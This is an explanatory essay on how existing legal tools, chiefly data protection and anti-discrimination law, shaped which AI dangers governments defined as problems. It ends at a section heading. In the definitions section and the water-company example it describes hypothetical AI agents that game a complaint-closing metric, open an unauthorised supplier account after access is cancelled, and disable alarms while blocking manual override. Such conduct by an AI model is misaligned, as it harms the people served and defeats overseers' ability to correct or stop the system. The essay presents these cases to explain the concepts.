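# How ready-made policy solutions shaped which AI dangers were defined as problems

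## What it means for a solution to come before its problem

In agenda-setting research, political scientists study why governments take up some problems and pass over others. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) starts from the premise that officials face more problems than they have attention for, so only some reach the agenda, the short list of matters officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. A problem's severity surely affects whether it reaches the agenda, and whether someone already has a remedy to offer may matter too.

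A policy tool (or instrument) is a legal or administrative technique that a government can use, such as a licence, a fine, a reporting duty or an export ban. In solution-first policymaking, a tool and its advocates exist before anyone matches the tool to a problem. If this happens often, governments should take up a danger more readily when an existing tool can address it than when the danger is equally serious but no such tool exists. Artificial intelligence (AI) offers a test of this prediction. Governments that took up AI could use data protection law, anti-discrimination law, product safety law, product liability and export controls, none of which was created for AI, and some added a duty to report very large training runs. The question is whether those tools influenced which dangers of AI counted as problems, or whether governments only applied them to dangers that people had already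 recognised.

Textbooks say that policymakers first define a problem and then find a remedy. Béland and Howlett (2016), in *How Solutions Chase Problems*, trace that order to Harold Lasswell and the other founders of the policy sciences in the 1950s and 1960s. Early critics such as Herbert Simon and Charles Lindblom mostly doubted that officials could find the best remedy and said less against the order itself, so it survived largely intact. But in 1984 John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied the US federal government, found that "advocacy of solutions often precedes the highlighting of problems".

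The order matters because an available solution can influence how a problem is defined. A problem definition turns a condition into a matter for policy by setting out what is wrong, who is harmed, what causes it and who should act. Lorries driving past a school, for example, are a condition. A council that already owns weight-limit signs will find it easier to define the problem as heavy lorries endangering children than as diesel fumes, which also come from light vans. This can happen without anyone on the council being cynical.

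### The garbage can model

Kingdon built on *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972), a paper about how universities make decisions. It describes "organized anarchies", whose members have vague and inconsistent preferences, do not really understand how their organisation works, and drift in and out of decisions as their time allows. A meeting then becomes a garbage can into which people drop problems and solutions, and the result depends on what else is in the can and on which other meetings are open at the time.

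Problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities flow into the can more or less independently of one another. Choice opportunities are occasions, such as a budget or an appointment, when the organisation has to decide something. The paper describes a solution as "somebody's product". Its example is the computer, which it calls "an answer actively looking for a question" rather than just a remedy that payroll managers discovered when they needed one. A solution can be said to chase a problem in the sense that the people who make and sell it look for problems it could solve.

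The three authors also turned the idea into a computer simulation, with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. Resolving a problem takes a certain amount of energy, meaning attention and effort. The decision-makers together supply 5.5 units per period, and a "solution coefficient" of 0.6 scales this down, so the whole run has 0.6 × 5.5 × 20 = 66 useful units. The twenty problems need 22 units in total under a light load and exactly 66 under a heavy one. Decision-makers give their energy to whichever choice is closest to completion, and problems attach to choices by the same rule. An "access structure" fixes which problems may attach to which choices. It ranges from allowing any problem to enter any choice to allowing each problem to enter only one, which is roughly the position of a complaint that only one specialised regulator has the power to hear.

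The simulation gives less support to the solution-first idea than its fame suggests. In the verbal theory, particular solutions meet particular problems, but the program left this out for simplicity and kept only a coefficient for the rate at which problems are solved. It models attention, timing and access. The claim about solutions rests on the verbal argument and the seven studies of universities behind it. Cohen and colleagues said the theory would describe part of what almost any organisation does, but never all of it.

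### Kingdon's streams and the policy window

Kingdon extended the model from universities to national government and divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention, the policy stream contains ideas and worked-out proposals, and the politics stream contains elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. Each has "a life of its own", according to a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*. One reason Kingdon gave for the independence of solutions is that people produce and debate them partly to keep their jobs or expand their units.

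Most policy proposals fail. Kingdon compared the policy stream to the primeval soup in which molecules floated before life began. Specialists raise ideas over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in draft bills, and the ideas combine or fade, often over years. He called the slow work of getting others used to a proposal "softening up". The Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* lists the tests that lasting proposals meet as technical feasibility, a fit with decision-makers' values, a reasonable cost and some appeal to the public. An existing law has an advantage on nearly all of these tests because it has already worked somewhere, a legislature has already accepted the values in it, and an office already has staff who know how to run it.

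A policy window is a short period in which policy entrepreneurs can join a problem, a worked-out proposal and political will. These entrepreneurs are people who spend time and money on getting a proposal adopted. In the United States, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), attention can turn to a subject quickly, but solutions take a long time to mature, and most windows close before anyone uses them. The most obvious reason to expect ready-made tools to do well is that there is no time to invent one once a window opens.

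The theory also allows for policies that start with a problem. Kingdon did describe advocates who look for current problems to which they can attach a "pet solution", a line Hudson quotes in *Instrument Constituencies*. But Nikolaos Zahariadis, whom Hudson also quotes, distinguished two ways of joining the streams. If the window opens because of a pressing problem, officials search for a remedy, much as textbooks describe. If it opens because of politics, such as a change of government, they may start from a policy they already favour and look for a problem to attach it to. Because both orders are possible, each case needs evidence of which one occurred.

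That evidence has been uneven. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 journal articles that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022, and they report a standing complaint that many applications lack rigour and use the same words for different things. Åsa Knaggård objected to Kingdon's own account in 2015, arguing that it treats joining a problem to a solution as the same act as defining the problem, which leaves no room for people who define problems but have no solution to promote. She called such people problem brokers. If they are common and effective, problems can have a settled definition before anyone attaches a solution to them.

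### Instrument constituencies

Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, complained that Kingdon never made clear who was moving solutions along in his streams. Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons had offered one answer in 2014, in *Instrument Constituencies and the Supply Side of Policy Innovation*. An instrument constituency is a network of experts, officials and firms held together by commitment to one policy tool, whatever problem it is used on. Two kinds of promise keep it going. Functional promises are about what the tool will do for the public, while structural promises are about what it will bring the members, such as posts, contracts, research programmes and a new profession. A later chapter by Voß and Simons, *Instrument constituencies*, describes the members as people who live for the instrument and also live off it.

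Two older concepts are closely related to the instrument constituency. An epistemic community is a group of experts who share knowledge of a subject and work on defining the problem. An advocacy coalition is a political alliance whose members share beliefs and fight to get them enacted. *Instrument constituencies and public policy-making* (Béland, Howlett and Mukherjee, 2017) uses climate policy to distinguish the three. The epistemic community works on what climate change is and does. The instrument constituency favours tradable pollution permits and would favour them for other pollutants too. Advocacy coalitions fight over how far government should intervene in the economy. One person can belong to all three groups. The practical way to tell them apart is to ask whether a member would be least willing to give up the diagnosis, the tool or the political beliefs.

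Pension privatisation, which replaces guaranteed state pensions with personal savings accounts, shows such a constituency at work. Chile adopted it in the early 1980s under military rule. Neoliberal economists then promoted the Chilean model abroad, often regardless of how well a country's existing pensions were doing, according to Béland and Howlett, and the World Bank endorsed the idea in 1994. Advocates linked it to worries about ageing populations, so an existing solution was attached to a new problem. Adoptions declined after the mid-2000s, but the advocacy continued. Constituencies also oppose each other, as when the International Labour Organization defended social insurance against the personal accounts that the World Bank favoured.

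Béland and Howlett aim to show that instrument constituencies exist outside environmental policy, and they do not offer a strict causal argument. Piross (2024), in *Instrument constituencies in the policy process*, reviewed 17 case studies and found that much of what they report, such as conferences, journals and busy networks, is just as likely to appear around an epistemic community or an advocacy coalition. Fewer findings distinguish an instrument constituency from these groups by showing the same people promoting the same tool across different problems and policy fields. In Mexico, for example, a programme that pays landowners for looking after ecosystems began with environmental aims and later became an anti-poverty policy.

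### Emissions trading, step by step

Under emissions trading, a government limits the total pollution from a group of plants, issues allowances that add up to that limit, and lets the owners buy and sell them. Suppose two plants emit 100 tonnes each and the government wants 50 tonnes less. Plant A can cut for $10 a tonne and plant B for $50. If each has to cut 25 tonnes, the total cost is $1,500. If they can trade, A makes the whole cut for $500 and sells its spare allowances to B for between $10 and $50 a tonne. Either way, the two plants emit 150 tonnes in total.

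*Policy instruments as innovation in governance* (Voß, 2007) traces emissions trading to two origins, one academic and one practical. On the academic side, Ronald Coase's work of 1960 opened the way to tradable rights as an alternative to taxes and direct rules, John Dales applied the idea to pollution in 1968, and W. David Montgomery formally proved its efficiency in 1972. On the practical side, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, was setting emission standards plant by plant, and industry complained of a "growth ban". Between 1972 and 1975, officials improvised the "bubble", which let a company exceed the standard at one facility if it stayed below the standard at another. A year later they extended the principle to deals between companies. The problem that emissions trading first eased in practice was therefore the burden of existing pollution regulation.

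Young economists in the agency's planning office saw that the improvised rules and the academic theory fitted together. The Carter White House supported their experiments from 1978 because it wanted an answer to complaints about excessive regulation, and the Reagan administration's programme of "regulatory relief" helped too. Environmental groups sued because they thought it wrong to put pollution up for sale. A 1985 evaluation found that firms seldom traded and had saved little. These results were blamed mostly on incomplete application of the theory, so the failure became an argument for more emissions trading.

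Acid rain gave the tool its big opportunity. The problem had reached the political agenda during the 1980s, but several bills to extend emission standards to older plants had failed. Around the 1988 presidential election, a group of policy entrepreneurs launched Project 88, which united industry, environmental organisations, officials and academics in support of market methods. Its report deliberately avoided "debates over specific environmental goals" and proposed only better mechanisms. The new Bush administration took up the plan, final rules followed in January 1993, and by 1994 there was a working market in sulphur dioxide allowances.

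American diplomats then got emissions trading into the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, despite European resistance. When the negotiations stalled, the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, encouraged companies to set up internal trading schemes. BP announced one in 1998, and Shell followed soon after. Banks, brokers and consultancies that hoped to earn fees from carbon markets formed an international association in 1999. By Voß's account, European critics began to support trading around 2000, largely because they had come to believe it would arrive anyway, and the debate moved from whether to adopt it to how to do so. According to *EU Emissions Trading* (2011), the European Union adopted its emissions trading directive in 2003 and the scheme began in 2005. Hauck, Noisten and colleagues (2026) describe it as still a central instrument of European climate policy.

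The same tool, then, was applied to the cost of clean-air rules, then to acid rain, then to climate change, and gained supporters along the way. This is about as clear a case of a travelling solution as the literature has. It supports a modest version of the theory, but it is not enough to establish the bold version, in which tools decide which problems get attention in the first place. Acid rain was on the agenda before Project 88 and would have been there without it. The size of the cut also came from elsewhere. The cap matched what plants would have emitted if the 1970 standards had covered all of them, a long-standing demand of environmentalists. Even the failed bills of the 1980s had contained flexible provisions to reduce the cost, so having such a tool available was not enough until the politics changed. The tool and its advocates did help in a narrower way, by breaking a deadlock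 and settling the form of the remedy.

### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

Some dangers that people see in AI are old ones in new settings, such as unfair hiring or leaked personal data. Three others need definitions.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints, and the agent's developers trained it to close as many as possible. The agent closes complaints without solving them, which is what the training rewarded but not what anyone wanted.

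Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Imagine a small firm that lets an agent order its stock. On a Saturday the owner notices crates of goods that nobody needs and cancels the agent's access, but the orders keep coming, because the agent had opened a second account with the supplier and is still using it. (Legal definitions of loss of control differ from this one and from each other.)

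Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system for a harmful purpose. For example, a scammer might clone a young man's voice, call his grandmother and ask for money.

These can overlap, but none implies another. The shop's complaints agent is misaligned, but the shop hasn't lost control of it because it can still switch it off. People can also lose control of a system that isn't misaligned, for instance when copies of it are running on machines that nobody has kept track of. The difference matters considerably in law because the swindler is a familiar kind of wrongdoer, with an intention and a victim, while in the shop and the stockroom it is much less obvious who did wrong, or whether anyone did. A legal tool that works only against a wrongdoer may not apply in those cases.

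### Four questions, and what would count against the theory

The same four questions can be put to each tool that governments have used on AI.

- What was the tool built for? The original purpose tends to survive in the definitions, the penalties and the habits of the office that runs it.
- Who carried it to AI, and what did they stand to gain? In Britain, people from the American emissions-trading network sat regularly in the working groups that designed the national scheme. Names and meetings of that sort are worth more than a general resemblance between two laws.
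- What must a danger look like for the tool to apply? Emissions trading needs a substance that someone can measure at the chimney, in tonnes that count as equal wherever they come from. Other tools need an identifiable victim, say, or a defect, or a number above a threshold.
- What dropped out of view? With emissions trading it was partly the moral objection to selling a right to pollute, and partly the question of who pays, which economic models left out because it does not affect overall efficiency. Hauck and colleagues add the conflict between economic growth and the limits of the planet, which a debate about prices tends to miss.

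Dates alone are weak evidence that a solution shaped its problem. Nearly every law is older than modern AI, so nearly every legal response to AI will look as if the solution came first. Piross makes the related point that disproving the textbook order does not establish that an instrument constituency was at work, since other explanations also depart from that order. Stronger evidence would be that people started with one worry and, once a particular tool was under consideration, restated it in terms the tool could handle. Participants' admissions that they were looking for a use for their tool would be stronger still. Counts of which dangers AI policy documents mention can reveal a gap but not its cause.

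Several findings would count against a solution-first account. The strongest evidence would be a concern that clearly preceded the tool and reshaped it, so that legislators rewrote its definitions or powers to cover a danger it could not previously address. A new tool made for a danger that had no remedy would be nearly as strong, as would a danger that officials ignored for years although a usable law already existed. Piross notes that the case for an instrument constituency weakens if a tool's advocates never apply it to a new problem as circumstances change. A scandal, a lobby or an election might also explain the choice of problem, with officials merely using the tool they had available.

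## Data protection law: from automated decisions to chatbots

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the European Union's main law on information about people. It grew out of concerns about government computers in the 1970s. In 1974 the newspaper Le Monde revealed a plan to link French citizens' files across ministries through a single identity number, and after the outcry France passed a data protection law in 1978. An EU directive followed in 1995, and the GDPR later replaced it. Data protection law therefore began much as textbooks describe policymaking, as a response to a problem that had already been identified.

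Lawmakers wrote data protection laws with records in mind, but several provisions also applied to the chatbots that acquired millions of users in the winter of 2022–23.

### The provisions that reached AI

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information, true or false, relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The law applies only where somebody processes personal data. Processing covers almost anything one can do with data, from collecting it to deleting it.

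An organisation that decides why and how to process personal data needs a legal basis for the processing. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six, including the person's consent, a contract with the person, and the organisation's "legitimate interest", provided the person's own interests do not outweigh it. These bases suit a gym that keeps its members' addresses far better than a company that copies a large part of the web to train a model, since most of the people mentioned there have never dealt with the company.

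The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. In a typical case, a credit file lists a debt the customer has already paid, and somebody can find the entry and change it.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. The French law of 1978 had already barred officials and companies from judging someone's behaviour solely from a computer-generated profile. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 broadly, holding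 that a German credit agency's score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 22 hardly figured in the chatbot cases, although it looks more like a rule about AI than anything else in the GDPR. A chatbot that answers a question is not usually deciding anything about anyone, and regulators relied instead on the general rules about legal basis, information and design.

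### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a data breach exposed some users' personal data and chat queries. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while the authority investigated. The Garante's president issued the order alone under an urgency procedure, and the other members ratified it on 8 April.

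Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four grounds for the order. OpenAI gave no notice to the people whose data it collected. It had no proper legal basis for training its algorithms on that data. ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts, so the processing was inaccurate. Finally, OpenAI's terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, but OpenAI did not check users' ages, which exposed younger children to replies "totally inappropriate for their degree of development and self-awareness".

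Formally, the measure only limited data processing temporarily. But ChatGPT cannot answer users without processing their data, so OpenAI blocked access from all of Italy.

The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out the conditions for lifting the order. It listed nine measures, seven of them due by the end of April. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT, and show it to users when they registered. It had to offer tools for objecting to that use and for correcting false personal data, or erasing the data if correction was technically impossible. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data and had to choose between consent and legitimate interest. It also had to add an age gate that turned minors away based on the age they entered.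 The two later measures were a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) recorded that the Garante lifted the order on 28 April, after OpenAI reported its changes.

The worry about children began with what ChatGPT might write to a ten-year-old, but the Garante responded by requiring a question about the user's age. A regulator with authority over content could have required different replies. Only one of the nine measures, the correction tool, dealt with what ChatGPT wrote.

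After further investigation, the Garante decided on 2 November 2024 to fine OpenAI €15 million, and it announced the fine in December. OpenAI also had to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 data breach to it, had not identified a legal basis before training began, had an inadequate privacy policy, lacked age checks, and had not carried out the earlier campaign. It did not list a breach of the accuracy principle, although false statements had been one of the four grounds for the original order.

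On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI over which regulator was in charge. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its EU base in one member state answers mainly to that state's authority in cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by that date, and it had sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The judge held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland, because the Garante had not reached a final decision by then. The court did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, so it is not known whether it would have found the training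 lawful.

Lawyers disagree about what happens next. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) assumes that the Irish authority will now take up the alleged breaches. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary by legal scholars, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any base there. If Ireland can't, a company could launch first and open an EU office later, and no regulator could then fine it for the launch. The scholars' reading seems more worrying, but only a ruling from the Court of Justice would probably settle the matter.

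### Replika, and the protection of children through data law

The Garante had acted against another chatbot, Replika, almost two months before it acted against ChatGPT. Replika, run by the American company Luka, offers a "virtual companion" that a user can set up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cites detailed press reports of tests of the app as the reason for looking into it.

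The authority worried that Replika gave replies at odds with the protection due to children and vulnerable people. Luka said the service was for adults, but it had no way to check ages. As with ChatGPT, the Garante limited the processing of Italian users' data, and Luka blocked the app in Italy. In June 2023 the Garante set conditions for the app's return, including a new privacy policy, an age gate and a "cooling-off period" to stop a rejected child from entering another date of birth. Luka also had to submit plans for keeping minors out and for letting users flag inappropriate replies.

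The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) found that Luka had broken the law, and the authority's press statement, *AI* (2025), announced a fine of €5 million. By February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing personal data, and its privacy policy was inadequate. The age checks Luka later added were weak. The 24-hour cooling-off period failed if the user browsed in private mode and entered a new email address, even a non-existent one. A child who had registered with a false date of birth could later correct it in the profile and keep chatting.

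The listed breaches include the lack of an adequate way to find out whether a user is a child, but not holding unsuitable conversations with children. Vulnerable adults, whom the original order also covered, got even less protection, because an age gate admits a lonely or suicidal 30-year-old as readily as any other adult. This is fairly good evidence that the Garante's concern changed to fit the legal tool it had. It began with press reports about harmful conversations, and more than two years later its findings concerned legal bases, privacy notices and dates of birth.

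Under pressure, Luka did offer a change that went beyond the Garante's findings. In June 2023 it offered to end sexual conversations for users in Italy. The Garante did not include this among the conditions it then set. A regulator that can block a service in a country can get changes that its statute doesn't mention, at least from a company that wants to return.

### False statements as inaccurate data

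noyb is an Austrian organisation that brings data protection complaints on behalf of individuals. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure, who was presumably noyb's founder, Max Schrems, according to Christakis, in *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR*. OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date and could only block it in response to certain prompts.

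The next complaint, filed with the Norwegian authority in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and gone to prison for 21 years. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In the complaint, noyb (2025) called the output defamatory and argued that it breached the accuracy principle. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine.

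According to noyb, a statement about an identifiable man is personal data even if it is false. It argues that OpenAI processes that data when its model generates the statement, so OpenAI must take every reasonable step to keep it accurate. In noyb's view, a notice telling users that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't satisfy that duty. European regulators' joint ChatGPT taskforce also concluded, in 2024, that such warnings help but are not enough.

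A false statement by a language model is hard to correct because the model has no entry for Holmen that a clerk could amend. It produced the false story by calculating which words were likely to come next. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search, and noyb acknowledges in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer. noyb still objects that the false data may remain somewhere in the model, and that only retraining could remove it for certain. Applying the accuracy principle here raises the question of whether a model "contains" a falsehood that it no longer produces, which did not arise with credit files.

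Defamation law already covered false statements that damage a reputation. In April 2023 an Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had generated a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. noyb treated the same kind of harm as a data quality problem, as one would expect from an organisation that specialises in data protection.

Restating the problem as one of data protection also had practical advantages. Defamation normally requires that someone else has received the false statement, and as far as the complaint shows, only Holmen had seen it. He feared that it might leak or that ChatGPT might repeat it to others. Data protection law does not require that anyone else has seen the statement, and a complaint to a regulator costs far less than a lawsuit.

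But the accuracy principle covers only a small part of the problem of chatbots making things up. If a chatbot invents a safe dose for a medicine, the error arises in the same way as in Holmen's case and may be more dangerous, but the principle doesn't apply because the dose isn't personal data.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California stayed closer to the older concern about automated decisions. In 2020 its voters approved a ballot measure that created a privacy agency and required it to write rules on automated decision-making technology. The agency's ambitious early drafts covered software that merely helped a person decide, some profiling for advertising, and the use of personal information to train certain systems. Businesses objected that a privacy agency was trying to regulate AI in general, and in April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom warned it against going too far. The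 agency then narrowed the text and removed its references to artificial intelligence.

The final rules, approved in September 2025, apply to technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business must give notice before it uses such technology, explain on request how it reached its decision, and usually let people opt out or appeal to a human. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

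Article 22 bans certain automated decisions, with exceptions, while California allows such decisions but gives people a right to refuse them. Both define the danger as a machine making a decision about a particular person. A companion app's conversation with a teenager would ordinarily fall outside California's rules. Rather than extend those rules, the state passed a separate law on companion chatbots in 2025, which requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. This counts against a strong solution-first account, because legislators who already had a data protection tool made a new one for a harm that the existing tool didn't cover.

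### Why this tool was the first to hand

In March 2023 the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, but every member state already had an authority to enforce the GDPR, with staff, investigators and the power to fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The GDPR also applied to companies with no office in Europe if they offered services to people there. Anyone could complain, and groups such as noyb could complain on their behalf. Il Foglio (2023), an Italian newspaper, observed that the ChatGPT order had reminded the public that data protection law already regulated AI. In Kingdon's account, policy windows close before most new proposals are ready, but the Garante needed no new legislation and acted within ten days of the breach.

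The Garante also stood to gain a larger role. In 2024 it told Italy's parliament and government that it had the expertise and independence to enforce the AI Act, but the government chose two other agencies. In its review of 2025 the Garante (2026) lists companion chatbots, deepfakes and AI in schools alongside aggressive telemarketing and the protection of workers, and describes its own role as central. Piross treats the use of one tool across such different problems as the better sign of an instrument constituency. The Garante's legal duty to enforce the GDPR wherever personal data is involved weakens this evidence, because the Garante would have been active in most of these fields even without any ambition to expand.

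### A harmful action without personal data

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to run its pumps and asks it to reduce the electricity bill. The agent finds that pumps use more power when they respond to low-pressure alarms, so it disables the alarms. An engineer notices and tries to switch to manual control, but the agent has changed the settings that would allow it, and by the evening a hospital has no water.

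The agent used pressures, flow rates and electricity prices. None of these is personal data, so it needed no legal basis to use them. The accuracy principle doesn't help either, and the readings may have been accurate anyway. Article 22 protects people against automated decisions about them. The patients suffer badly from this decision, but the agent made it without processing any information about them.

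A lawyer might still argue that the GDPR applies, because the engineer's user account is probably personal data. If the agent had altered the account, the company might have to report a data breach. The regulator could then investigate how well the company secured its staff's login details, but not why the agent resisted an engineer. Misalignment and loss of control can both occur without personal data, so the GDPR can address them only when they happen to involve it.

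This falls outside the law's purpose, so it would be unfair to call it a failure of the law. It matters here because data protection law was the first tool that European governments used on chatbots, and the early official account of what was wrong with chatbots came from people whose job was to look for personal data.

### The harms were already there

Those people did have real harms to look at, some of them on record before the Italian orders. In South Korea, a company trained a chatbot called Lee Luda on billions of private messages, and in early 2021 users found that it could disclose names and addresses from them. The country's privacy regulator fined the company that April. Also in 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that prompting GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, could recover passages of its training data word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.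 In 2022 the Garante fined Clearview AI €20 million for building a face recognition database from photographs on the web. The breach of March 2023 had also exposed real users' data.

Data protection law fits the dangers of training data and leaks, and the plainest explanation is that regulators applied the right law to a recognised harm. The record does not bear out the claim that the law invented a privacy problem in order to have something to solve. The case that the law influenced how problems were defined is much stronger where it fits the danger poorly. Chatbots' unsuitable conversations with children and false accusations of murder would have been problems without any data protection law, but regulators would probably not have defined them as problems of age gates and data accuracy.

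### Enforcement and reform in late 2026

Formal penalties have been rare. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) found in March that the Garante was the only European authority to have published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, although several others had opened investigations in 2023. Luka was already challenging the Replika fine in court when the Garante announced it.

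Informal pressure has had more effect. Ireland's data protection authority persuaded Meta to pause training its models on Europeans' public posts in June 2024, and Meta resumed almost a year later with better notices and an easier way to object. The same authority took X to court in August 2024 over the use of posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop. In early 2025 Italy's Garante restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and the restriction was still in force in March 2026. All these interventions concerned how companies obtained and handled data.

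Meanwhile, the EU is revising the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a definition of personal data that Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) describes as more "relative", under which information would count only if its current holder could identify the person. The GDPR would then have covered less of AI. The member states resisted this change. A February 2026 draft deleted the new definition, according to the campaign group EDRi (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition.

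The same position would make it easier to train AI on personal data, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, criticises as a weakening of privacy. Here governments are reshaping data protection law to suit AI, whereas the solution-first account predicts that the existing law would shape how they define AI's dangers. The pressure comes from a wish for more AI development in Europe, not from a newly recognised danger.

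Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, and the changes were still proposals in mid-November. By then, the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the German news site netzpolitik.org cited a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used GDPR requests for their own data to defend their rights at work.

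## Anti-discrimination law: bias measured as a ratio of hiring rates

Under California's rules on automated decisions, a rejected job applicant can ask how an employer's software reached its decision. She can't learn from the answer whether the software rejects women more often than men, because that requires comparing groups of applicants. American employment law has had a standard way of making that comparison since 1978.

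### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can break this law without intending to discriminate, if a hiring practice that applies to everyone alike screens out one group more than another without good reason. This is called disparate impact, or adverse impact. In 1971, for instance, the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a diploma and test scores for its better jobs. These requirements kept out Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that they had much to do with the work.

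Selection rates nearly always differ a little between groups, so enforcers needed a way to decide which differences deserved attention. In August 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII against private employers, and three other federal agencies jointly issued *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Under this rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

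If an employer selects 40 of 100 applicants from one group and 60 of 100 from another, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.60, and their ratio is 0.67. That is below 0.8, so the employer can expect scrutiny. Selecting 48 people from the first group would have raised the ratio to 0.8.

A low ratio only starts an inquiry. The employer can answer that its test measures something the job requires, and much of the 1978 text explains how to prove that.

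The figure is also crude. An employer that hires 4 of 100 applicants from one group and 6 of 100 from the other gets the same 0.67, although two more hires from the first group would close the gap. The rejection rates, 96% and 94%, are almost identical. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls four-fifths a rule of thumb and cites critics who consider it arbitrary. But courts had dealt with the rule for decades, and employers knew it well.

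The guidelines never covered everyone the law protects. Their scope clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000) excludes employers' duties not to discriminate by age or "handicap", which come from separate statutes.

### New York's bias audits

Local Law 144 grew out of New York City's troubled efforts, from about 2017, to make its own algorithms more transparent. City council member Laurie Cumbo proposed a law on hiring software in early 2020, and the council enacted it in late 2021. According to Wright and colleagues, it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted the final rules on 6 April 2023 and began enforcement on 5 July (Perkins Coie, *New York City Adopts Final Rules*, 2023).

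The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. These employers must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit results on their website and tell candidates that they use the software. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

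The auditor has to report an "impact ratio", which is calculated by the same division as in 1978. If the software gives scores rather than selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. For example, if a tool scores 100 women and 100 men, and 45 of the women and 55 of the men score above the median, the rules require the auditor to report a ratio of 45 ÷ 55 = 0.82. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 5 of them are women, the ratio for getting an interview is 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33.

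Auditors must compare applicants by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women and white men. They do not have to compare applicants by age or disability, so the law has the same gap as the 1978 guidelines, which were written more than forty years earlier.

The city's rules set no minimum impact ratio. Under Local Law 144, an employer whose software has a ratio of 0.67 can publish that figure and keep using the software, though other discrimination laws still apply. Six weeks after the city adopted its rules, the EEOC linked its own guidelines to AI in *Title VII and AI* (2023), which discusses how adverse impact under Title VII may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

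### Few audits, and mostly good results

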